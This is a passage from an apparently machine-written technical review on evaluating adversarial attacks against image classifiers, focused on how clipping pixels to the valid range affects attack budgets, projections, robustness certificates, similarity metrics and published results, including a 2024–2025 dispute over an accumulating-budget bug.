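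The last row is an exception because the defence makes gradients unreliable. The best single attack there was an ℓ1 version of Square Attack, which tries random square patches without using gradients. It reduced accuracy to 20.2%. The original Square Attack places its candidates on the surface of the ball and then clips them, which worked poorly for ℓ1. Croce and Hein instead triple the proposed change and project it exactly.

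On ImageNet, with a budget of 60, ℓ1-APGD lowered the robust accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 to 6.3%, compared with 11.5% for SLIDE. The difference was much smaller for an ℓ2-trained model, at 43.6% and 44.7%.

Training against a weak attack can also leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten-step SLIDE, it learned to resist that attack, but its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero. Training against ten-step ℓ1-APGD prevented this drop. They suspect the drop occurs because SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of pixels, but they have no final explanation.

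### A cap on each pixel

The same projection can enforce a third limit. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) adds a cap c on the change to any single pixel value. In the projection formula, c replaces r_i wherever c is smaller. A cap of 1 has no effect because the pixel range already prevents larger changes.

The study tested three ℓ1 attacks on six undefended models, for 18 settings in all. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each setting, the selected cap was the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. These caps ranged from 2/255 to 32/255 and kept a median of 97% of the original success. The median size of the largest change fell by 80%.

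The caps are more informative than the 97% figure, because the selection rule guarantees that every setting keeps at least 95%. They show that these attacks can usually succeed without the large changes they normally make. The study also ran the uncapped attack with the same total change as each successful capped perturbation. For ℓ1-APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, so the capped attack spread its changes out rather than just making fewer of them.

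Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap. On an ImageNet vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped attack is allowed to use every capped perturbation, so its search must have missed many that would have succeeded. In a similar case on a ResNet-50, the capped attack's lead fell from 4 percentage points to 2 when both attacks had five runs instead of one.

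Results were less consistent on models with adversarial training. ℓ1-APGD met the 95% target with a cap of 32/255 on one model trained against ℓ1 attacks, but missed it with every cap tested on two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

The comparison most relevant to clipping used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, with a cap of 16/255. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* either enforced the cap at every step or ran the attack without it and clipped the finished perturbation:

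| Attack | Success when clipping afterwards | Success with the cap in the search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45.5 points |
| FMN (minimum-norm) | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88.1 points |

Clipping after the search removes part of the change, and the attack can't make up for it elsewhere in the image. This weakens FMN more because, like ℓ1-DeepFool, it is a minimum-norm attack, so removing even a little of the change can make it fail.

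Range clipping causes a loss for the same reason, but these figures can't be used to predict its size. A cap of 16/255 cuts every change larger than that, whereas the pixel range cuts only changes that would push a pixel past black or white.

The study also measured visibility on ImageNet with LPIPS and DISTS, which use neural networks to estimate how different two images look. Lower scores mean the images look more similar. Each row compares the uncapped attack with the attack at its selected cap on a ResNet-50.

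| Attack | Cap | Success rate | Median LPIPS | Median DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN | 8/255 | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

LPIPS fell by 68% for ℓ1-APGD, 26% for SLIDE and 38% for FMN. Both scores also fell when the study compared only images on which both the capped and uncapped attacks succeeded, so the improvement did not come from losing the hardest images. The study did not test human viewers, and the uncapped scores were already low, so it's unclear whether anyone would notice the difference.

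### A budget that clipping can break

Clipping to the pixel range may leave part of an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget unused, but it cannot push the attack over that budget. This guarantee does not hold for a Wasserstein budget, which limits how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, measured as the share of the image's total brightness that moves multiplied by the distance it travels. Shifting an object by one pixel uses little of this budget, although it may change many pixel values.

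Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that an attack by Wong, Schmidt and Kolter could exceed its Wasserstein budget because it clips images after projecting them onto that budget. The original attack often used less than half of its budget, so clipping rarely pushed an image over. Stronger attacks used more of the budget, and clipping then left images 50% over on average and more than 200% over in some cases.

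This can happen, for example, in a row of nine greyscale pixels. The first two have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the next six are black, and the last is 0.6, so the total brightness is 2. The attack moves 0.3 from the second pixel to the first. This moves 15% of the total brightness by one pixel, so the cost is 0.15.

The first pixel is now at 1.2, and clipping cuts it to 1. Total brightness falls to 1.8, so the last pixel's share rises from 30% to 33.3%. The Wasserstein distance compares these shares, so clipping has the same effect as moving 3.3% of the brightness seven pixels to the far end. The distance is now 0.339, which is 126% over a budget of 0.15, although clipping changed only one pixel and moved it closer to its original value.

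Hu and colleagues also found that the earlier definition put no limit on overall brightness. Dividing every pixel of an MNIST image by 30 has zero transport cost under that definition, because each pixel keeps the same share of the total brightness. This change made a model trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassify 86% of the test images. Their definition therefore requires an adversarial image to have a transport cost within the budget, the same total brightness as the original, and all pixel values between 0 and 1.

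Hu and colleagues changed the projection to enforce the pixel range. The earlier attack used Sinkhorn iteration, which solves an approximate version of the transport problem by repeatedly updating a set of multipliers. Hu and colleagues add a limit on each pixel's brightness to the problem, with its own multiplier, so the projected image stays within the range and needs no clipping. For attacks, the iteration stops only when the transport cost exceeds its limit by at most about 1% and the total brightness is within about 1% of the original.

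Limiting the search to the pixel range raised the time for an attack on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the multipliers of the previous one reduced it to 38 minutes.

With the old attack steps, the average budget needed to fool a standard MNIST model rose from 0.443 to 0.460 once the projection enforced the pixel range. Hu and colleagues then used larger steps that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the average fell to 0.135. The better projection kept this stronger attack within its budget, to a small tolerance, but was not what made it stronger. An evaluator who uses any budget other than ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ should check the perturbation against it again after clipping.

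### Testing the projection code

Projection errors are hard to spot from the attack's results, so it helps to test the projection code separately. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* describes three checks on random inputs. The projected point must satisfy every limit, a point that already satisfies them must not move, and with a cap of 1 the code must give the same result as the standard projection onto the ℓ1 ball and the box.

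Code that projects onto the ball and then clips would pass the first two checks, because its results are always valid and it leaves valid points unchanged. Only comparing its output with a known exact projection reveals the mistake. The two-pixel example is a quick version of this test. For x = (0.9, 0.5), u = (1.5, 0.7) and a budget of 0.4, the code should return (1.0, 0.7). If it returns (1.0, 0.5), it is clipping after the ball projection.

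## Running an attack without clipping to study the model

A researcher may attack a network to learn how it works, regardless of whether anyone could deliver the attack. Limiting pixels to the valid range then needs a different justification, and clipping can distort what the researcher is studying. Some measurements improve without the limit, while others need it but require a better way to enforce it than clipping.

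### Shapes hidden in perturbations

An adversarial perturbation usually looks like random noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that it contains shapes a person could recognise. They thought these shapes were hard to see because a network's gradient is noisy and each network has learned only part of what an object looks like. Averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the parts.

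They used 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and 270 networks. For each photograph, they made ten copies per network, added faint random noise to each copy and attacked it. They then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph into one. Their main attack was Kurakin and colleagues' iterative method with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, or about five steps of 8-bit brightness. They also used DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

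The averaged perturbations often looked like a photographic negative of the original image, darkening the bright parts of the object and lightening the dark parts. This lowers the contrast of the features that matter for classification, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. To display the effect, they multiplied each perturbation by −1 and rescaled the result to the brightness and contrast of an ordinary photograph.

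People could often name the object from the perturbation alone. Menn and colleagues divided the 200 perturbations from the iterative attack into four sets, and twelve people labelled each set, choosing from the 20 classes. Average accuracy was 80.7%, leaving out the highest and lowest score for each set. Guessing would give 5%. VGG-16, a network outside the 270, also did much better on averaged perturbations than on those from a single ResNet-50:

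| Attack | VGG-16 accuracy, one source network | VGG-16 accuracy, average over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative method | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

In a control without the added noise, the average of 270 perturbations still showed the shapes, though less clearly.

### How clipping draws the photograph

Menn and colleagues left their adversarial images unclipped because clipping itself would have made the perturbations look like the photograph. A white pixel can't get brighter, so after clipping its change is zero or negative. Multiplying the perturbation by −1 for display makes that change zero or positive, so the pixel shows up bright. A black pixel can't get darker, so it shows up dark.

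This would happen even if the perturbations contained no shapes at all. Suppose each one were pure noise that raises or lowers every pixel by 0.02 with equal probability:

| Pixel in the photograph | Average change, unclipped | Average change, clipped | Clipped change as displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (1) | 0 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black (0) | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

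Averaging would make the effect easier to see. With 2,700 independent perturbations, the noise left in a clipped white pixel is about 0.0002, so the offset of 0.01 is about fifty times larger. Rescaling the average to the contrast of a photograph would then magnify the offset. Perturbations from similar networks aren't really independent, so less of the noise would cancel, but the offset would remain.

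At this budget, clipping mainly affects pixels within about 0.02 of black or white, so it would leave only a weak imprint of many photographs in the perturbation, but a strong imprint of MNIST digits. Menn and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with a budget of 0.2. A separate test network recognised 57% of the averaged perturbations from the iterative attack, compared with 18% of those from a single network. If they had clipped the images, even random noise could have ended up showing the digits, and the 57% would have meant very little.

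They show the effect of clipping each perturbation before averaging, using one photograph of a lemon. The clipped version has brighter colours, and its outlines match the photograph more closely. They did not ask people or networks to label clipped perturbations, so we can't tell how much clipping would have added to the 80.7%.

Dropping the clip was the right choice because the study measures resemblance to the original image, and clipping creates such resemblance. A useful control would be to clip and average pure noise in the same way, then ask people to name the object. How often they succeeded would show how much recognition clipping can produce by itself.

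The usual formula for Carlini and Wagner's attack can only produce valid pixel values, so they stay in range even without a later clip. Menn and colleagues don't mention changing the formula. They ran all their attacks with the Torchattacks library, and anyone repeating the study or building on its results for this attack should first check whether the library's code enforces the range by default.

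### Would the averaged perturbations work as real attacks?

Menn and colleagues also tested whether the averaged perturbations still fooled networks. They kept only the sign of each value, multiplied it by 0.02 and added the result to the photograph. The table gives average accuracy on the three test networks other than ResNet-50, which had produced the single-network perturbations:

| Change to the photograph | Average accuracy |
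|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| Random signs | 82.0% |
| Iterative attack on ResNet-50 alone | 63.3% |
| Iterative attack averaged over 270 networks | 13.2% |

Most of the effect came from the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline. Applying only that part lowered average accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Applying only the background part left accuracy between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background covered slightly more than half of the image area.

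The study reports no accuracy on clipped images, so the 13.2% accuracy describes the networks as mathematical functions. Clipping would probably make little difference, because the budget is small and a masking perturbation darkens bright pixels and lightens dark ones, which moves both away from the limits of the pixel range. This is an inference from the description of the effect. Testing the same 200 images again after clipping them and rounding them to 8 bits would show whether it is correct, and would take little computation.

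### Directions that stop being orthogonal

Other researchers study the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a network's label changes. They often want to know how many independent directions lead from an image to a nearby part of the boundary. They count these by looking for orthogonal directions, which are at right angles to each other (their dot product is zero).

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted such directions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, using a linear approximation of the loss. If each perturbation must raise the loss by at least a fraction α of what an equally large step along the gradient would achieve, at most 1/α² orthogonal perturbations qualify, and never more than the input dimension d. For example, if one fifth of the gradient's effect is enough, there can be 25.

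"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, on a fully connected MNIST network with an ℓ2 budget of 5, an average of 44.28 orthogonal perturbations per image succeeded, of which 24.87 also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 succeeded and 2.24 also fooled the second network. These experiments clipped all pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

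He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the decision boundary along random orthogonal directions. On MNIST they used 784 directions, as many as there are pixels in an image, and searched both ways along each one.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, point out a flaw in both studies. Clipping changes some pixels and not others, so it can turn a vector to point in a new direction. An image of two black pixels, x = (0, 0), is enough to show this:

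| | Intended change | Change after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| First direction | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4, 0) |
| Second direction | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Dot product | 0 | 0.08 |
| Angle between them | 90° | 63° |

The opposite of the first direction, (−0.4, 0.2), becomes (0, 0.2) after clipping. Clipping therefore reduces the angle between the two directions from 180° to 90°.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the constructions from both studies on 100 MNIST images. After clipping, no pair of vectors was still orthogonal in either case, and most angles between the random directions were well below 90°. This is consistent with a rough calculation. If every pixel is black or white and the directions are random, clipping removes about half of each vector's components and leaves the vectors about 71° apart (the cosine is 1/π).

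The criticism affects some conclusions more than others. Vectors can be independent without being orthogonal. In the example, (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.4) still span the plane, so losing the right angle did not lower the dimension. But clipping can lower it. A change of (−0.2, −0.4) is also orthogonal to the first direction as it was before clipping, and clipping removes this change completely. The figure of about 25 shared directions is therefore unreliable as a measure of dimension.

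Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations from the space spanned by their vectors, and these fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. This result does not depend on exact angles, so it still supports their broader claim that adversarial images fill large connected regions.

Clipping mainly weakens He and colleagues' claim to have searched the whole input space, because clipped directions no longer cover it evenly. Their paper does not mention clipping, so this criticism depends on Paiton and colleagues' account of the method. He and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones by the boundaries around them. That result can still hold, because the classifier only needs measurements that differ between the two kinds of image, which doesn't require orthogonal directions.

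Without clipping, the vectors would have stayed orthogonal in both studies. But Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could use one network to fool another, and answering that requires valid images.

The same paper leaves out a validity condition elsewhere, for good reason. Its second dataset describes Android apps by features that are either 0 or 1. The paper rounds every changed feature to 0 or 1 when counting attack directions, but not when measuring the distance between two networks' boundaries, because rounding would have made the search too coarse to give accurate distances. This distance is a property of the networks, so fractional features do no harm in measuring it.

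### The range as a constraint of the search

Paiton and colleagues keep the range but build it into the search. To find direction number m, they solve

minimise 1/L(x + δ_m) + κ · ‖δ_m‖

subject to three conditions: the network mislabels x + δ_m, every pixel of x + δ_m lies between 0 and 1, and δ_m is orthogonal to every direction already found. L is the loss, and κ is a weight that the program tunes as it runs. A general-purpose optimiser called Ipopt enforces all three conditions together. The first direction points to the nearest boundary the search can find, and later ones tend to be longer. No clipping is necessary, so the vectors remain orthogonal.

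The search found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, but fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the MNIST images. Paiton and colleagues suspect the search was harder on MNIST because its pixels lie so close to the limits.

The geometry of the box supports this explanation. A valid perturbation can only raise a black pixel and only lower a white one. If an image has only black and white pixels, two valid perturbations that change the same pixel must change it in the same direction, which adds a positive amount to their dot product. No other pixel can add a negative amount to cancel it, so the two can be orthogonal only if they change entirely different pixels. Each new orthogonal direction on such an image is therefore limited to pixels that the earlier ones left unchanged.

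The accuracy of the normally trained networks fits this picture. The columns show accuracy when each image moves a fixed ℓ2 distance along one of its directions:

| Direction | CIFAR-10, distance 0.25 | MNIST, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2nd | 4.8% | 18.3% |
| 4th | 6.7% | 71.6% |
| 10th | 10.5% | 93.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the tenth direction is almost as harmful as the first, while on MNIST the fourth is already much weaker. The range condition may be only part of the reason, since the datasets and networks differ in other ways. Repeating the MNIST search without the condition would help separate its effect from theirs. If the second search found many more short directions, their scarcity in the first would come from the range condition and not from the network. An unclipped run is clearly justified here, alongside the constrained one.

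### Boundaries outside the pixel range

Paiton and colleagues did let the search leave the valid pixel range in another part of the study. To see how the boundary behaves between the directions they had found, they drew 100 random combinations of these directions for each image and searched along each combination for the boundary. They then checked whether each boundary point was a valid image.

On CIFAR-10, at least 40% of the sampled boundary points were within the valid pixel range for the normally trained network, and at least 60% were for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, the share was much lower. With six directions to combine, the normally trained network's boundary lay outside the pixel range 90% of the time.

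These counts show how much of the decision boundary near an image lies outside the valid pixel range. An attack that clips at every step can't produce them, because it never tests points outside that range.

The paper reports distances only to valid boundary points. This probably makes the boundary look closer than it is for the network as a function, because distant boundary points are more likely to lie outside the valid pixel range. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the distance to the boundary grows slowly and smoothly as they combine more directions, but it may grow faster for the function as a whole. Reporting the distances to all boundary points alongside those to the valid ones would show whether it does.

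### Guarantees for the whole ball

An attack can only show that a model fails. A robustness guarantee, or certificate, proves that no perturbation in a given set changes the label. The guarantee therefore depends on whether that set includes perturbations that produce invalid images.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee that includes them. Their method takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies, passes each copy through f and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

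R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

The theorem covers every x + δ in the ℓ2 ball of radius R around x, whether or not it is a valid image.

The noise also pushes pixels out of range. In half of the noisy copies, a white pixel ends up above 1, and with σ = 0.5 even a mid-grey pixel leaves the range about 32% of the time. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before normalising the colour channels and describe no clipping between the two steps. They clip noisy images only to print them as figures.

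A developer could still clip the noisy copies. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so clipping can count as the first step of f. But the developer then has to apply the same clipping both when estimating p_A and when running the system. Otherwise the estimated probabilities are for a different classifier, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3, using more noise for the larger radii. A ball of radius 3 includes invalid images, such as those with one pixel changed by almost three times its full range. Ignoring the invalid images would not give a larger radius. A second theorem shows that if p_A and p_B are all we know about f, the guarantee can't extend to any perturbation beyond R, even one that produces a valid image.

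They also attacked their ImageNet classifier to see how far beyond R its label held. Their version of PGD projected onto the ℓ2 ball and ignored the pixel range. This suits the purpose because R applies to the whole ball, including images with pixel values outside the valid range. If even an invalid image just outside the ball changes the label, the ball can't be much larger.

### Guarantees for valid images only

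*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) takes the opposite approach. Its verifier works on networks made of piecewise-linear steps, such as the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. It translates the network into linear constraints and yes-or-no variables that record whether each unit is on or off. A solver then looks for an image that is within the budget, has all pixels between 0 and 1, and is mislabeled by the network. Given enough time, it either finds such an image or proves that none exists.

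This proof does not cover invalid images. For example, if a single pixel is at 0.95, the budget is 0.1 and the label changes only above 1.03, the verifier searches from 0.85 to 1, finds no failure and certifies the image. An unclipped attack can push the pixel above 1.03 and succeed. Both results are correct, but a guarantee for the whole interval from 0.85 to 1.05 would be false.

An evaluator who combines attacks and guarantees therefore needs to know which set each one covers. A guarantee gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, but not always for the same set:

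| Result | Robust accuracy over the whole ball | Robust accuracy over valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for the whole ball | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| Guarantee for valid images | No bound | Lower bound |
| Attack with the range enforced | Upper bound | Upper bound |
| Attack without the range | Upper bound | No bound |

If a verifier certifies 95% of images within the pixel range and an unclipped attack leaves 93% correct, the two results are consistent, because the attack can also use values outside that range. If out-of-range values can reach the model, clamping its input to the range extends the verifier's guarantee to them.

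An exact verifier could also measure the effect of the pixel range better than a pair of attacks, such as Ding and colleagues' PGD runs, because it makes no search errors. Tjeng and colleagues show how large these errors can be. They tested small convolutional networks of one design on MNIST, each trained for a particular ℓ∞ budget:

| Budget ε | Error found by PGD | Exact error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
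| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At a budget of 0.4, PGD underestimated the error by almost ten percentage points. The effects of the pixel range that Ding and colleagues measured were all much smaller.

Running the verifier again without the range condition would avoid this problem. It would probably take longer, because a black pixel at ε = 0.1 could then vary from −0.1 to 0.1 instead of from 0 to 0.1, and wider intervals leave more units that could be either on or off. With the range condition, verifying one of these networks took about 3.5 seconds per image, or roughly ten hours for the whole test set on eight processors, so a slower run should still be feasible. The difference between the two exact errors would be the share of test images that the network gets wrong only when pixels can take impossible values.

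## Judging what people can see

An ordinary screen shows a pixel value of 1.05 as white, just as it shows 1. Anyone who opens an unclipped adversarial image therefore sees its clipped version, which may not be the image that fooled the model.

Plotting software can also distort images. Matplotlib, a common Python library, clips colour images, but by default it shows the lowest value in a greyscale array as black and the highest as white. If the values in an unclipped MNIST digit run from −0.3 to 1.3, a background pixel at 0, which should be black, appears dark grey.

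### Changes that a screen cannot show

Suppose an attack adds 0.07 to a bright pixel and to a mid-grey one:

| | Bright pixel | Mid-grey pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Value the model receives | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Value on the screen | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Change for the model | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Change for the viewer | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The missing 0.05 in the bright pixel counts towards the norm and may help to change the label, but viewers cannot see it. For the two pixels together, the ℓ2 size is 0.099 at the model's input and 0.073 on the screen. The ℓ∞ size is 0.07 in both places because the grey pixel shows its whole change, so readers cannot tell from the ℓ∞ size that part of the perturbation is invisible.

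Noise also looks different on white than on grey. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can move two neighbouring mid-grey pixels 16/255 apart by brightening one and darkening the other. Two white pixels can move only 8/255 apart on the screen, because the brightened one stays white. Random noise therefore has half as much contrast on a white page as on a grey one, and it slightly darkens the white page.

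The norm of an unclipped perturbation overstates what people see. Printing the clipped picture beside the success rate of the unclipped array is a more serious mistake, because the success rate was measured on a different image. To judge visibility, the evaluator should clip and round the image once, then compute the similarity scores on that version, show it to the human viewers and run the model on it.

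### Similarity scores on out-of-range values

Papers often replace human viewers with a similarity score. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives identical images a score of 1. Its formula includes small constants that depend on the width R of the pixel range, so computing the score requires a value for R.

Take a flat white area in which the attack raises or lowers each pixel by 8/255 at random. With the usual constants, the score is very nearly

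SSIM ≈ C / (C + v), where C = (0.03 · R)²

and v is the variance of the attacked pixels. The correct R for images from 0 to 1 is 1.

| Image that the software scores | SSIM with R = 1 | SSIM with R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped values | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Displayed image | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The correct score is 0.79. Scoring the unclipped values makes the change look much worse than it does on a screen, and doubling R makes it look milder. In this example the two errors happen to cancel, so making both also gives 0.79.

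It is easy to double R by mistake. If no range is given, scikit-image's *skimage.metrics* assumes 2 for floating-point images, because the library allows their values to run from −1 to 1. Its documentation warns about this, recommends always specifying the range, and notes that "negative light intensities are nonsensical".

TorchMetrics, another common library, handles out-of-range values in a way that depends on one argument, `data_range`. According to Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)*, the user has three choices:

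- **A pair of limits, such as (0, 1).** The software clamps both images to these limits first, so the score describes the displayed image, apart from rounding.
- **A single number, such as 1.** This sets R. The documentation mentions clamping only for a pair.
- **Nothing.** The software takes R from the data, as the maximum minus the minimum. An MNIST image running from −0.3 to 1.3 gives an R of 1.6, which makes C about 2.6 times too large.

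LPIPS compares a neural network's internal activations for two images, and lower scores mean the images are more similar. In *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues tell users of the original software to scale pixel values to between −1 and 1. A value of 1.05 on a 0-to-1 scale then becomes 1.10, and the network may respond to a difference that no viewer could see.

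Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* describes the same default, with a setting called `normalize` for images from 0 to 1. If a user forgets to turn it on, the network receives images with half their contrast and with black turned to mid-grey. The imaging library deepinv has an option that raises an error if values lie outside 0 to 1. It can also rescale each image by its own minimum and maximum, but this is a poor choice for this purpose because a single pixel at 1.05 would shift the rest of the image, moving a mid-grey of 0.50 to 0.476.

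Even a correctly computed score is hard to interpret without a reference point. In the 8/255 attacks of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, which used valid 8-bit images, the average LPIPS was 0.067 and the average SSIM was 0.892. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of only 0.006, but a harmless crop of two pixels followed by resizing gave 0.074, slightly worse than the attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their perturbation small rather than invisible, because it was visible in a minority of the images on close inspection.

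*RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives scores for larger budgets too:

| Budget | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

*RAID* adds that a low score supports the claim that measured distortion is low, but not that people cannot see the change. LPIPS is still a better guide than the norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested just noticeable differences across several kinds of attack and found a correlation of 0.94 between human judgements and LPIPS computed with AlexNet. Even an untrained network did better than ℓ2 distance. These results support using LPIPS to rank attacks, as with the capped ℓ1 attacks earlier, but they do not establish a score below which people cannot see a change.

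### When clipping leaves a visible edge

Clipping can also make a perturbation easier to notice if the perturbation, unlike noise, has a shape that clipping can spoil. Clipping damaged the shadow-like perturbations of Dabouei and colleagues most at edges and in finely detailed parts of the photograph.

A row of four pixels that crosses from a white object to a grey background shows why. The attack brightens all four by 0.10, which is as smooth as a change can be:

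| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smooth change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Change after ordinary clipping | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Change after one round of repair | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.100 |

After ordinary clipping, the perturbation jumps by 0.08 at the object's edge. Skipping the clipping step would not remove the jump viewers see, because the screen clips the image anyway. To avoid the jump, the attack has to find a perturbation that needs no clipping.

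Dabouei and colleagues repair the perturbation with a procedure they call SmoothClip:

1. Mark every pixel above 1 in one mask and every pixel below 0 in another.
2. Blur both masks with the filter that made the perturbation smooth.
3. Multiply each blurred mask by the largest overshoot on its side and by a step size, and subtract the results from the perturbation.
4. Repeat until the whole image is valid.

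The last row of the table shows one round with a step size of 1 and a blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours. The jump has become a gentle slope. The second pixel is still at 1.027, so the procedure would continue.

The repair reduces the change even at pixels that would have stayed within range, such as the third pixel here, so it may undo the attack. SmoothFool checks the label after each repair and takes another smooth step if the label has not changed. With mild smoothing, it fooled the tested networks on more than 99.9% of images. Dabouei and colleagues accept the larger perturbations because smooth changes are harder to notice than noise of the same size.

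### A budget error that people could see

A dispute in 2024 and 2025 concerned perturbations that were plainly visible, though it did not involve the pixel range. It was about a defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a multi-resolution self-ensemble, which gives a network several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions from many of its layers. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, reported an attack that cut the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

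Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to a coding error. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The code kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point in each round, but each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the perturbations added up. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. It could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds.

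Fort prints an example at 83/255 in which the damage is obvious. A change of 160/255 is more than half the pixel range, enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so we can't judge a defence by its near-zero accuracy at that size. Clipping pixels to the valid range would not have exposed the error, because a valid image can still differ from the original by 160/255. Someone could have caught it by looking at the attacked images or comparing them with the original photographs.

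The attack's developers accepted the finding. Zhang agreed with Fort's assessment by email on 10 December 2024, and two days later Tramèr publicly called the problem "an unfortunate mistake". Their corrected version, from February 2025, reports robust accuracy of 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10, measured on 100 test images.

Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a properly limited attack. He calls the figure preliminary, and he tested a stronger model than the public demonstration version that Zhang and his co-authors attacked, so both results can be right. The 14% also has a standard error of about 3.5 points because it comes from 100 images. The original claim of near-zero accuracy was wrong, but the corrected attack still defeats the demonstration model on most images.

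### Attacks that change what people see

Fort's second claim matters more for judging visibility. He says some of his own attacks stayed within 8/255 and still seemed to change what the image showed. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. The attacks had changed the model's answer from house to road on one image and from sea to mountain on the other. Most of the audience gave the same wrong answers as the model.

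If people often agree with a model's label for an attacked image, attack success rates overstate how badly the model fails. An evaluator counts a house labelled "road" as an error on the assumption that the picture still looks like a house. If people also see a road, the attack has changed the picture's content as well as the model's output.

The lecture is weak evidence for how often it happens. Fort chose the two images, and people are more likely to agree with the model when they pick from a short list of classes than when they answer freely. He reports no vote counts and no control group that saw the unaltered images, so some people might have had trouble with the originals too. The corrected *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* found that only some of its perturbations were interpretable, which is consistent with the effect being real for some images.

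A proper test would choose a few hundred successful attacks at random, then show the original images to one group of people and the attacked versions to another. Each person would name the class from the full list. The test would measure the share of images for which each group gives the same class that the model gave the attacked version. The second group's share minus the first's would estimate how many of the "successes" really changed the image's content.

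### How often people notice a perturbation

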